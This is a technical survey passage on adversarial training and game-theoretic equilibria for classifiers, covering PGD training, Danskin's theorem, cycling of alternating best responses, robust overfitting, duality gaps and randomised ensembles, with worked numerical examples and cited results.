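The convergence theorem makes no assumption about why the population responds. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) treats both changes people make for their own benefit and adversarial changes, which aim to damage accuracy as much as possible, as performative. But an attacker's motive can affect whether the sensitivity condition holds. In the one-parameter example, suppose $z$ would be 1 and a hostile population can shift it by up to 0.8 to maximise the lender's loss. The population raises $z$ to 1.8 if $\theta$ is below 1 and lowers it to 0.2 if $\theta$ is above 1. This jump at $\theta = 1$ violates the sensitivity condition, and retraining alternates between 1.2 and 0.13.

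A lender can still get a guarantee by randomising. Farina and Perdomo show that drawing a model at random from the series produced by a no-regret algorithm is stable up to the algorithm's regret per round. Stable here means that no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the data that this random choice produces. The result holds for any response, including hostile and discontinuous ones, as long as the algorithm can keep its regret low, which usually requires a convex loss. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data is one such algorithm. Against the hostile population above, it moves $\theta$ towards 1, the value a Stackelberg leader would also choose.

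The lender may need many models, and deploying a new one is often slower and more expensive than collecting data. The method in Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments finds a mixture within $\delta$ of stability after roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If $\rho\le 1$, the lender can replace that mixture with its average, a single model that is just as close to stable.

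Randomising helps the lender less than it helps the airport police, because the population responds to the particular model drawn. A stable mixture can also have a high loss. In the example where the outcome is always on the opposite side of 1/2 from the prediction, the stable mixture has a loss of about 1/4, no better than predicting the toss of a fair coin.

A lender may also misjudge how borrowers respond to its model if it watches only its existing customers. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. It proves limits on the gap between the model's loss on the sample and its loss on the population, and these limits loosen as the model's influence grows. In this case, a lender's retraining could converge on data from current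 customers and still produce a model that fails on new applicants.

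## Adversarial training of a linear classifier: retraining that cycles

Hostile applicants can keep a lender's retraining from converging. An attacker who can shift every input slightly can do the same, even when the classifier is very simple. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training against such an attacker can cycle forever, even though every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier.

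An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. Adversarial training is a standard defence. In each round, the attacker alters every training image, within a fixed budget, to raise the classifier's loss, and the defender then updates the classifier to lower its loss on the altered images. If both sides optimise fully at each step, this is alternating best response.

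### The saddle-point problem

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $y$ is the correct label for the image $x$, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of allowed alterations $\delta$, typically those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The game is zero-sum, and the defender is a Stackelberg leader because the attacker sees $\theta$ before choosing $\delta$.

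Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random alteration within the budget, then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has gone over the budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they let each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale and trained with seven steps per attack. The resulting network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8 per cent after a 20-step attack. The same network with ordinary training scored 95.2 and 3.5 per cent.

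Training against a weaker attack can appear to succeed, as testing only three effort levels did in the effort game. A network trained against an attacker that took only one large step scored 95.1 per cent against that attack but 0.0 per cent against PGD.

### Danskin's theorem

The defender wants to lower the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, but the best attack changes as $\theta$ changes, so it isn't obvious how to compute the slope. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the answer if $S$ is compact and the gradient of $L$ in $\theta$ exists and is continuous. The slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is

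$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of best attacks. If there is only one best attack, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of the loss at that attack. The defender can then treat the attack as fixed, take a small step, and compute a new attack.

Mądry and colleagues went further and argued that the gradient at any best attack, unless it is zero, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Their co-author Cevher gives the example $L=\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ all attacks are equally good. If the attacker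 chooses $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, so the defender lowers $\theta$ and the worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the loss rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both.

In this example $\theta=0$ is already optimal, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, the defender can take a bad step even when a good one exists. Suppose two attacks are equally good and have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. A step in the direction $(-1,0)$ lowers the loss under the first attack but raises it twice as fast under the second. A step in the direction $(-0.1,-0.3)$ lowers both. This direction is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such an average over several attacks, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion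 of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later adapts it to language tasks.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Their networks contain units that make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD may find only a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the gradient at a suboptimal attack may be zero even when the defender could still improve. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to justify the method. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily, and PGD runs from 100,000 starting points per image ended with very similar losses.

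Those runs suggest that PGD attacks are close to the best that gradient-following methods can find. The simple form of Danskin's theorem needs a unique best attack, but the attacks in those runs were far apart, so the best attack may not be even approximately unique. This may do little harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, the method of Latorre and colleagues improved robustness faster early in training, but PGD training still worked better for networks with the usual components, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

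Even where Danskin's theorem applies, it justifies only a small update to the classifier before the next attack. It does not justify refitting the classifier fully to a fixed set of attacks, which is the procedure Balcan and colleagues analyse.

### Features that an attack can reverse

In their game, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. The defender minimises

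$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta))\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is the usual objective of a support vector machine, and the attacker maximises it. The attacker can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ when the label is 1 and $-\mu_i$ when it is −1, and the features are independent once the label is known.

A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|>\varepsilon$ and non-robust otherwise. The attacker can push the mean of a non-robust feature to zero or past it, so that on average the feature stops helping or points to the wrong class. The most damaging attack, $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, shifts every feature by the full budget in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, and is the same for all examples with the same label.

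Suppose a feature has mean 0.01 among examples labelled 1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. If the feature has a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.02, which moves the mean to −0.01. In the altered data the feature indicates the opposite class, so the refitted weight is negative. The attacker now adds 0.02 to the original data, which moves the mean to 0.03. The next refit makes the weight positive again, and the cycle repeats.

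The weights are easy to calculate if $\lambda=1$ and every example stays inside the margin, where the loss is linear. If the attack moves the mean to $m$, the defender minimises $1-wm+w^2/2$ and sets $w=m$. The table starts from $w=0.01$, the result of training on unaltered data, and compares full refitting on the latest attack with two alternatives.

| Round | Refit on the latest attack | Refit on all attacks so far | Move a tenth of the way to the latest refit |
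|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0062 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0046 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.0014 | −0.0004 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0026 |

The equilibrium weight is 0. Refitting on all past attacks moves the weight towards 0, much as averaging did in the patrol game. Small moves bring the weight close to 0 and then keep it between −0.001 and 0.003, whereas full refitting makes it swing between −0.01 and 0.03 indefinitely.

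### When training cannot converge

Balcan and colleagues prove the reversal for any non-robust feature. If its weight is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is then zero or positive. The classifier therefore changes in every round by at least the combined size of its non-robust weights. Training could still converge if those weights shrank to zero, so the proof requires data on which the defender keeps using them.

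Their data have one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and many weak, non-robust features with small positive means. In the simplified version of the theorem, the budget is more than twice each weak mean. Let $\mu'$ be the vector of weak means and $\sigma\ge 1$ an upper limit on the features' standard deviations. Training does not converge if

$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\lVert\mu'\rVert}+\frac{\lambda}{2\lVert\mu'\rVert^2}\right)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\sigma .$$

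The strong feature must be wrong often enough that the defender gains from using the weak ones. The regularisation must also be strong, but not too strong relative to $\lVert\mu'\rVert^2$, which grows with the number of weak features.

Under this condition, the weights on non-robust features always make up at least a fixed share of the total squared weight, and that total never falls below a fixed positive level. If the classifier converged, its changes from round to round would shrink to zero. The non-robust weights would then shrink to zero, and so would the total, which contradicts its lower bound, so the classifier cannot converge.

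The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the weak features have means and standard deviations of 0.01, the budget is 0.02 and $p=0.7$. Even the tighter version, which doesn't require $\sigma\ge1$, needs about 30,000 weak features, with $\lambda$ near 1. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so training may also fail to converge when it does not hold.

### An equilibrium with one classifier

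Balcan and colleagues prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists by constructing one. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget but each non-robust feature only by its own mean, which leaves that feature with mean zero for both labels. In the example, the attacker subtracts 0.01 instead of 0.02. A feature with mean zero can't reduce the defender's expected loss, and any weight on it adds to the regulariser, so the refitted weight is exactly zero. The attacker can't gain by changing its shifts either, because shifting a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss, and it has already shifted the robust features by the full budget.

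The equilibrium classifier is unique. In a zero-sum game, pairing the defender's strategy from one equilibrium with the attacker's from another also gives an equilibrium. So if $u$ and $v$ are classifiers from two equilibria, both are best responses to the same attack. The regulariser makes the defender's objective strictly convex, so the defender has only one best response to that attack, and $u=v$. Every equilibrium therefore gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. These results hold for any data with symmetric means and independent features, even though the game is not convex-concave. Other versions of the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

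The attack is not unique, which helps explain why alternating training misses the equilibrium. When a weight is zero, every shift of that feature is a best response, but only a shift that brings the feature's mean to zero gives the defender a reason to keep the weight at zero. The standard attack formula does not shift the feature, because $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$. A defender who started at the equilibrium classifier would then refit on a mean of 0.01 and reach the table's starting point, where the cycle begins.

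The defender can reach the equilibrium classifier by acting as a Stackelberg leader. The formula for the worst attack is simple enough to substitute into the objective, which leaves an ordinary minimisation problem:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a feature raises the average margin by at most $|\mu_i|$ and costs $\varepsilon$, so weight on a non-robust feature doesn't pay. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. In the one-feature example, the worst-case loss is $1-0.01w+0.02|w|+w^2/2$, which has its minimum at the kink at $w=0$. The equilibrium therefore lies exactly where the best attack is not unique and the simple form of Danskin's theorem fails.

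The substituted problem is convex, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* provides specialised solvers for such problems. A defender with a linear classifier and a known budget therefore has little reason to alternate between attack and retraining.

A classifier that ignores non-robust features may still do badly under attack, because the definition of a robust feature considers only the class means. Balcan and colleagues describe a feature whose class means differ by 2.1 times the attack budget. It counts as robust, but an attack can make the two classes look almost the same.

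### Tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits

Their synthetic test used 2,000 weak features with the means, standard deviations, budget and $p$ given above. Alternating training reached 100 per cent accuracy on unaltered data and 0 per cent under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70 per cent on both, the highest accuracy that the strong feature can provide.

A classifier can score 100% on unaltered data and 0% on attacked data. If all the weak features have weight 1, their sum for an example labelled 1 averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the classifier is almost never wrong. The attacker can subtract 0.02 from each of the 2,000 features, which lowers the sum by 40, to about −20. In the experiment, the weak features' weights did not all change sign together. After 50 rounds some were positive and others negative, but the positive ones were larger, so the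 classifier still got the unaltered data right.

The theorem does not cover this test, because its condition cannot hold for any $\lambda$ with only 2,000 weak features. The experiment used a $\lambda$ of just 0.01. Alternating training can therefore also fail in cases outside the proof.

Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack budget was 64/255 per pixel, and each round had a fresh attack followed by five gradient steps. At round 10, accuracy under attack was about 20 per cent with alternating training and 80 per cent with optimal adversarial training. The weights also changed almost three times as much per round under alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, accuracy was 0 with alternating training and about 50 per cent with optimal adversarial training. At 128/255, it was 0 with both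 methods.

The gap depended on how thoroughly the defender refitted the classifier to each attack. With one gradient step per round, alternating training and optimal adversarial training had similar accuracy under attack. Alternating training lost 10 points of accuracy with two steps and almost 20 with three, while optimal adversarial training improved slightly with more steps. Similarly, in the one-feature example, if one gradient step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the refitted value, five steps move it 41 per cent of the way, and the swings around zero become about four times as wide.

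Developers who train neural networks adversarially usually attack a small batch of images, take one gradient step on the attacked images, and move on to the next batch. This procedure is much closer to the right-hand column of the table than to full refitting, and Danskin's theorem supports it. The non-convergence theorem is therefore more relevant to a defender who collects a large set of attacks, trains until the model fits them, and only then collects more. It is not evidence that ordinary adversarial training of neural networks cycles.

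### Robust overfitting in deep networks

For a deep network, no formula gives the worst attack, so the defender cannot substitute it into the objective. Some guarantees extend a little beyond linear models. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, bound the number of training iterations needed for two-layer networks of any width if a linear classifier can separate the data. For larger networks and realistic images, the evidence comes from experiments.

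In those experiments the common problem is robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then falls as training continues, while accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy against a 20-step attack fell from a peak of 52.5 per cent to 46.2 per cent by the end of training, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.6 to 84.7 per cent.

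Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to an imbalance between attacker and defender. Developers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, partway through training. Overfitting followed whenever the researchers made this cut, but without it accuracy under attack stayed roughly level to the end. They argue that smaller steps let the defender fit finer details and so memorise the non-robust features in attacked training images.

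Suppose an attacked picture of a cat contains faint patterns typical of dogs. A network that memorises the picture learns to associate those patterns with cats, which makes real dogs easier to misclassify as cats. Wang and colleagues found that, after the cut, if the attacker had turned one class into another during training, test images of the second class became easier to misclassify as the first. Overfitting was worst at a moderate training budget of about 10/255. They suggest that weaker attacks add few non-robust features to memorise, while stronger attacks are too hard for the defender to memorise.

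As in the linear game, non-robust features make the defender do worse when it fits the current attacks too closely. But the networks don't cycle. Their accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving, so play on the training data could be approaching an equilibrium that works badly on new images. Wang and colleagues use "balance" to mean a level accuracy curve, and they don't test whether either player could gain by switching to a best response.

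Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss function instead. The attacker wants the classifier to make mistakes, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. These aims can conflict. Suppose there are ten classes, and one attack leaves the correct class at 11 per cent and every other class at 10 per cent or less. The prediction is still right, although the cross-entropy is 2.2. Another attack leaves the correct class at 49 per cent and raises a wrong one to 51 per cent, which makes the prediction wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.7. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first attack and fail to cause a mistake.

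In their version, the attacker tries each wrong class in turn and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which is a sound substitute for the error rate in the defender's problem because it is an upper bound on that rate. The game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different objectives.

Both groups largely eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack at the best point in training and at the end. The groups tested with different attacks, so only rows from the same group are comparable.

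| Source | Training method | Best, % | End, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Standard PGD training | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Smaller cut in learning rate, and a penalty for departing from an average of past models | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| Robey and colleagues | Standard PGD training | 45.9 | 39.5 |
| Robey and colleagues | Separate objectives for the two players | 45.2 | 45.0 |

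Neither explanation seems complete. Wang and colleagues removed the overfitting while their attacker still maximised cross-entropy, so that loss alone cannot cause it. Robey and colleagues removed it while still cutting the learning rate, so the cut alone cannot cause it either. Perhaps overfitting needs both a defender who can memorise the attacks and an attacker whose objective makes them easy to memorise, but neither group varied the two factors together. Separate objectives kept the final network about as good as the best one from standard training, while rebalancing also raised the best result.

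## Robust image classifiers: whether an equilibrium exists at all

The game between a linear classifier and an attacker has at least one equilibrium, though alternating training can fail to reach it. When the classifier is a neural network for images, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whether it has one can depend on small details, such as whether the game penalises the attacker for changing an image.

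Most papers on this game measure risk, the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The defender minimises the risk and the attacker maximises it.

### The duality gap

Write $R(h,a)$ for the risk when the defender uses classifier $h$ and the attacker uses attack $a$. A defender who moves first can hold the risk to $\min_h\max_a R(h,a)$, and one who sees the attack before choosing can hold it to $\max_a\min_h R(h,a)$. The duality gap is the difference:

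$$\min_h\max_a R(h,a)-\max_a\min_h R(h,a).$$

The gap is never negative, because a player in a zero-sum game never does worse by seeing the other side's move before choosing. A pure Nash equilibrium exists exactly when the gap is zero and both players can attain their best values rather than only approach them.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with a positive gap. Each input is a single number. Half the inputs are labelled negative and sit at 0. The other half are labelled positive and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left one labels inputs below −1/2 as positive, and the right one labels inputs above 1/2 as positive.

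The attacker moves every positive example to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. The attacker then only has to choose where to send the negative examples. At −1, only the left classifier gets them wrong, and at 1, only the right one does.

| Risk | Negatives move to −1 | Negatives move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 |

The defender's risk is 1 if it moves first and 1/2 if it moves second. Because of this gap of 1/2, there is no pure equilibrium, as in the guard and thief example. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin for each input to decide which classifier answers, and the attacker tosses one to decide where each negative example goes, the risk is 3/4 and neither side can improve on it alone.

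Networks and perturbations form infinite sets, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games does not guarantee such an equilibrium for them.

### An attacker who pays for every change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study binary classification where either class can occur anywhere in the input space. The defender can use the sign of any continuous function as its classifier. The attacker can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, and its payoff is the risk minus $\lambda$ times a penalty, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The penalty, which represents constraints such as limited computing power or the danger of detection, is either the share of examples moved or the average distance moved. They prove that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium under either penalty.

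The proof compares the two sides' best responses. An attacker who is penalised for changes moves only correctly classified examples within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, because the others are either already misclassified or too far away to flip. The attack moves these examples across the boundary, so the strip of width $\varepsilon$ on the positive side loses its positive examples. It keeps the negative examples that were already there and gains any that the attack moves in from the other side. The defender's best response is to classify the whole strip as negative, so the original classifier was not a best response to the attack on it.

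The argument does not apply when one class is so common everywhere that always predicting it is optimal. No attack can succeed against that constant classifier, and it is an equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues point out that even their game can have a pure equilibrium if the penalty is removed. Suppose the two classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2, and the attacker shifts every example by 0.5 towards the other class. The curves move closer together, but the best boundary is still at 0, and the attacker can do no better against it. Most of these shifts are needless, since moving an example from 5 to 4.5 doesn't change how it is classified. But together they keep the right class in the majority in the strip on each side of the boundary. If the attacker is penalised even slightly for each shift, it drops the needless ones and the equilibrium disappears.

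The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found for linear classifiers also depends on needless perturbation, since the attacker shifts zero-weight features without penalty. The two theorems do not conflict, because the attacker's payoff differs between them.

Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the defender's loss. In the linear game, penalising the attacker by 0.002 per unit of shift on the feature with mean 0.01 removes the old equilibrium but creates a new one, with a weight of 0.002 and a shift of 0.008. At that weight the attacker's gain from shifting exactly equals the penalty, and refitting on the shifted mean of 0.002 gives the same weight again. The new equilibrium exists because the linear game's loss changes gradually with the score, whereas an error count jumps when an example crosses the boundary.

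### When both sides may randomise

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both sides randomise. The defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker can choose a probability distribution over positions within $\varepsilon$ of each original example. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. If the loss counts errors and the network is continuous, upper semicontinuity only requires that a score exactly on the boundary count as an error.

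Under these assumptions the duality gap is zero. The expected loss is linear in the defender's probabilities and in the distribution of attacked examples. The set of distributions the attacker can produce is convex, because a mixture of two allowed attacks is also allowed, and compact, essentially because the attacker cannot move any example further than $\varepsilon$. A minimax theorem then implies that the order of play does not affect the value.

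The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach the lowest possible risk. The theorem therefore gives approximate equilibria, in which the defender's risk is within any chosen $\delta>0$ of the best possible. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has a finite list of classifiers. It also exists if the classifiers' parameters form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them. A continuous loss is lower semicontinuous, but an error count generally isn't.

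Randomising gives the attacker no extra power against a defender whose probabilities it knows, and matters only when the attacker has to move first. If the attacker may randomise and the defender may not, the remaining gap equals what the defender would gain by randomising, which is $1-3/4=1/4$ in the example with three points.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that the gap is zero for deterministic classifiers if the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. A defender can then average the parameters instead of randomising over them and do at least as well. This helps explain why the linear game has an equilibrium with a single classifier. The result has little relevance to image classification, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights, and other researchers have shown that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate under attack.

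For a fixed list of $L$ classifiers, there is a method that provably approaches the best mixture. In each round it attacks the current mixture and then shifts probability towards the classifiers that resist the attack. If the attack is accurate to within $\delta$ and no loss exceeds $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds has a risk within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum. With four classifiers, perfect attacks and $M=1$, 1,600 rounds are enough to come within 0.1. The hard part is the attack, since finding the best one against a mixture is usually NP-hard.

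### When the defender commits to one network

Most classifiers in use are single, deterministic networks. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that a Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender moving first exists for such networks when the width and depth are fixed, every weight lies between $-E$ and $E$, and the loss is continuous.

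A small change in the weights changes the loss on every altered image only slightly, so it changes the worst-case loss only slightly too. The worst-case loss is therefore a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of weights, so it attains its minimum. The network at the minimum, together with a best attack on it, is the equilibrium. Without a limit on the weights, there might be no minimum. For example, the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ keeps falling as $w$ grows.

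A leader needs only this minimum to be attained, because its network doesn't have to be a best response to the attack that follows. The duality gap can therefore stay positive, as in the three-point example, where the left classifier is a Stackelberg choice with a risk of 1. The equilibrium network also solves the saddle-point problem of Mądry and colleagues. The theorem proves that a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

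For a finite training set, Gao and colleagues compare three orders of play. The defender's loss is highest, or tied for highest, when the defender leads, and lowest when the attacker leads. The loss at the mixed Nash equilibrium lies between the two. In the three-point example, the loss is 1 when the defender leads, 3/4 at the mixed equilibrium and 1/2 when the attacker leads. An exact mixed equilibrium exists here by Glicksberg's theorem, which extends Nash's result to compact sets of strategies with continuous payoffs.

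They also state that one particular loss, the top wrong-class score minus the right class's score, gives a network the highest accuracy under attack that its structure allows. This second theorem is wrong. Suppose equal numbers of cats and dogs are at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$, the attacker can shift them by 0.1, and the classifier labels an example "dog" when $wx+b>0$, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Raising $b$ lowers the loss on dogs as much as it raises the loss on cats, so the average loss doesn't depend on $b$, and $w=1$ is optimal with any $b$. With $b=-0.5$ the classifier gets every attacked example right, but with $b=0$ it labels every cat a dog. The proof correctly shows that an attacker who maximises this loss also causes as many errors as possible, but it then assumes that a defender who minimises the loss also minimises errors.

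### Randomised classifiers on real images

Pinot and colleagues went on to argue that a defender should randomise. They prove that mixing any classifier $h_1$ with $h_2$, the best response to the attack on $h_1$, lowers the attacker's payoff. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.3 for moving an example, and the defender uses $h_1$ 80 per cent of the time. An attack that fools only $h_2$ works 20 per cent of the time, too rarely to justify the penalty. An attack that fools only $h_1$ is still worthwhile, but it now fails 20 per cent of the time. The proof requires $h_1$'s share to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so as the penalty approaches zero, the share has to approach 100 per cent and the benefit disappears.

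The practical version trains one network adversarially, attacks the training images, and trains a second network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. The mixture uses the first network 80 per cent of the time and the second otherwise. The attack on the mixture was PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, directed at its expected loss.

| Accuracy, % | Single network, unaltered | Mixture, unaltered | Single network, attacked | Mixture, attacked |
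|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83 | 80 | 42 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58 | 56 | 26 | 40 |

These large gains don't follow from the theorem, because PGD isn't penalised for the changes it makes. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture and gained only a little over 1 point on CIFAR-10. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. They considered the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions.

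*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the larger gains came from evaluating with a weak attack. The attack followed the gradient of the expected loss, which for linear classifiers amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture. Suppose an attacker can move a point a distance of 1, and has to move it 0.8 to the right to fool one classifier or 0.8 upwards to fool the other. Either move would fool the mixture half the time. The averaged attack moves the point diagonally, so it covers only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier.

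Their own attack, ARC, adjusts the perturbation to fool each classifier in turn and keeps each adjustment unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy. When every classifier in a mixture is linear and gets an example right, ARC provably finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them, if any exists. They rebuilt the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues and ran both attacks on them, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

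| Accuracy under attack, % | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

In every row the mixture is worse than the single network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities on CIFAR-10, the best choice was to use the first network every time. Restarting an attack from ten random points normally makes it stronger, but restarting the averaged attack raised the mixture's accuracy slightly, from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent, because that attack optimises the wrong objective.

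### When randomising helps

An exact formula explains why mixing classifiers can help and why it can fail. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that a mixture's risk under attack equals the average risk of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For each example, this gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool if it could choose a separate perturbation for each member, minus the largest share it can fool with a single perturbation. In the three-point example, each classifier has a risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 for the negative examples and 0 for the positive ones, which averages to 1/4, so the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

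A mixture therefore beats the best single classifier only if this gap exceeds the accuracy lost by including worse members. The second network in Pinot and colleagues' method had no adversarial training of its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag used it about 10 per cent of the time. If it fails on every attacked image, the members' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 is $0.9\times45.66$, or 41.1 per cent. The mixture's measured accuracy under ARC was 40.71 per cent, so having to fool both networks with one perturbation apparently hardly hindered the attacker.

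In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) responded to their own objection by giving conditions under which such mixtures help and a training method, BARRE, based on those conditions. They report that BARRE defends networks of several designs against strong attacks. A randomised mixture also needs less computation than a vote, because it runs only one network per image instead of all of them.

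Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes and no restriction on the classifier, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier labels $x$ positive. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that labels $x$ positive when $p(x)>t$. If $m$ is the lowest value of $p$ that an attacker can reach from a positive example, the attack succeeds against the randomised classifier with probability $1-m$. It succeeds against the deterministic classifier for every $t$ above $m$, which is also a fraction $1-m$ of the thresholds. The same reasoning applies to negative examples, using the highest reachable value of $p$. The average risk of the deterministic classifiers over all $t$ therefore equals the randomised classifier's risk, so at least one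 of them does as well or better.

In the three-point example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that predicts "positive" on both outer sides and has a risk of 1, while thresholds above 1/2 give one that always predicts "negative" and has a risk of 1/2. The defender needed to randomize only because the always-negative classifier was not available. If that classifier is allowed, there is a pure equilibrium in which the attacker moves every positive example to 0. Pydi and Jog had already proved that an approximate pure equilibrium always exists when there are two classes, no penalty and a free choice of classifier.

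With more classes, randomising can help even when the defender may use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five points in a ring, each with its own class, where an attacker can move neighbouring points to a common position. A deterministic classifier can give only one label there, so it cannot protect two neighbours and protects at most two of the five points, for a risk of 3/5. A randomised classifier can give each of the two neighbours' labels half the time wherever their ranges overlap, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

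With two classes, a ring like this must have an even number of points because neighbours need different labels, so a deterministic classifier can protect every other point. For more classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify three patterns of overlap, one of which is a ring of four or more points. Randomising can help only if at least one of these patterns is present. They also show that the benefit of randomising can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. However, these distributions are constructed and do not establish how often photographs overlap in this way.

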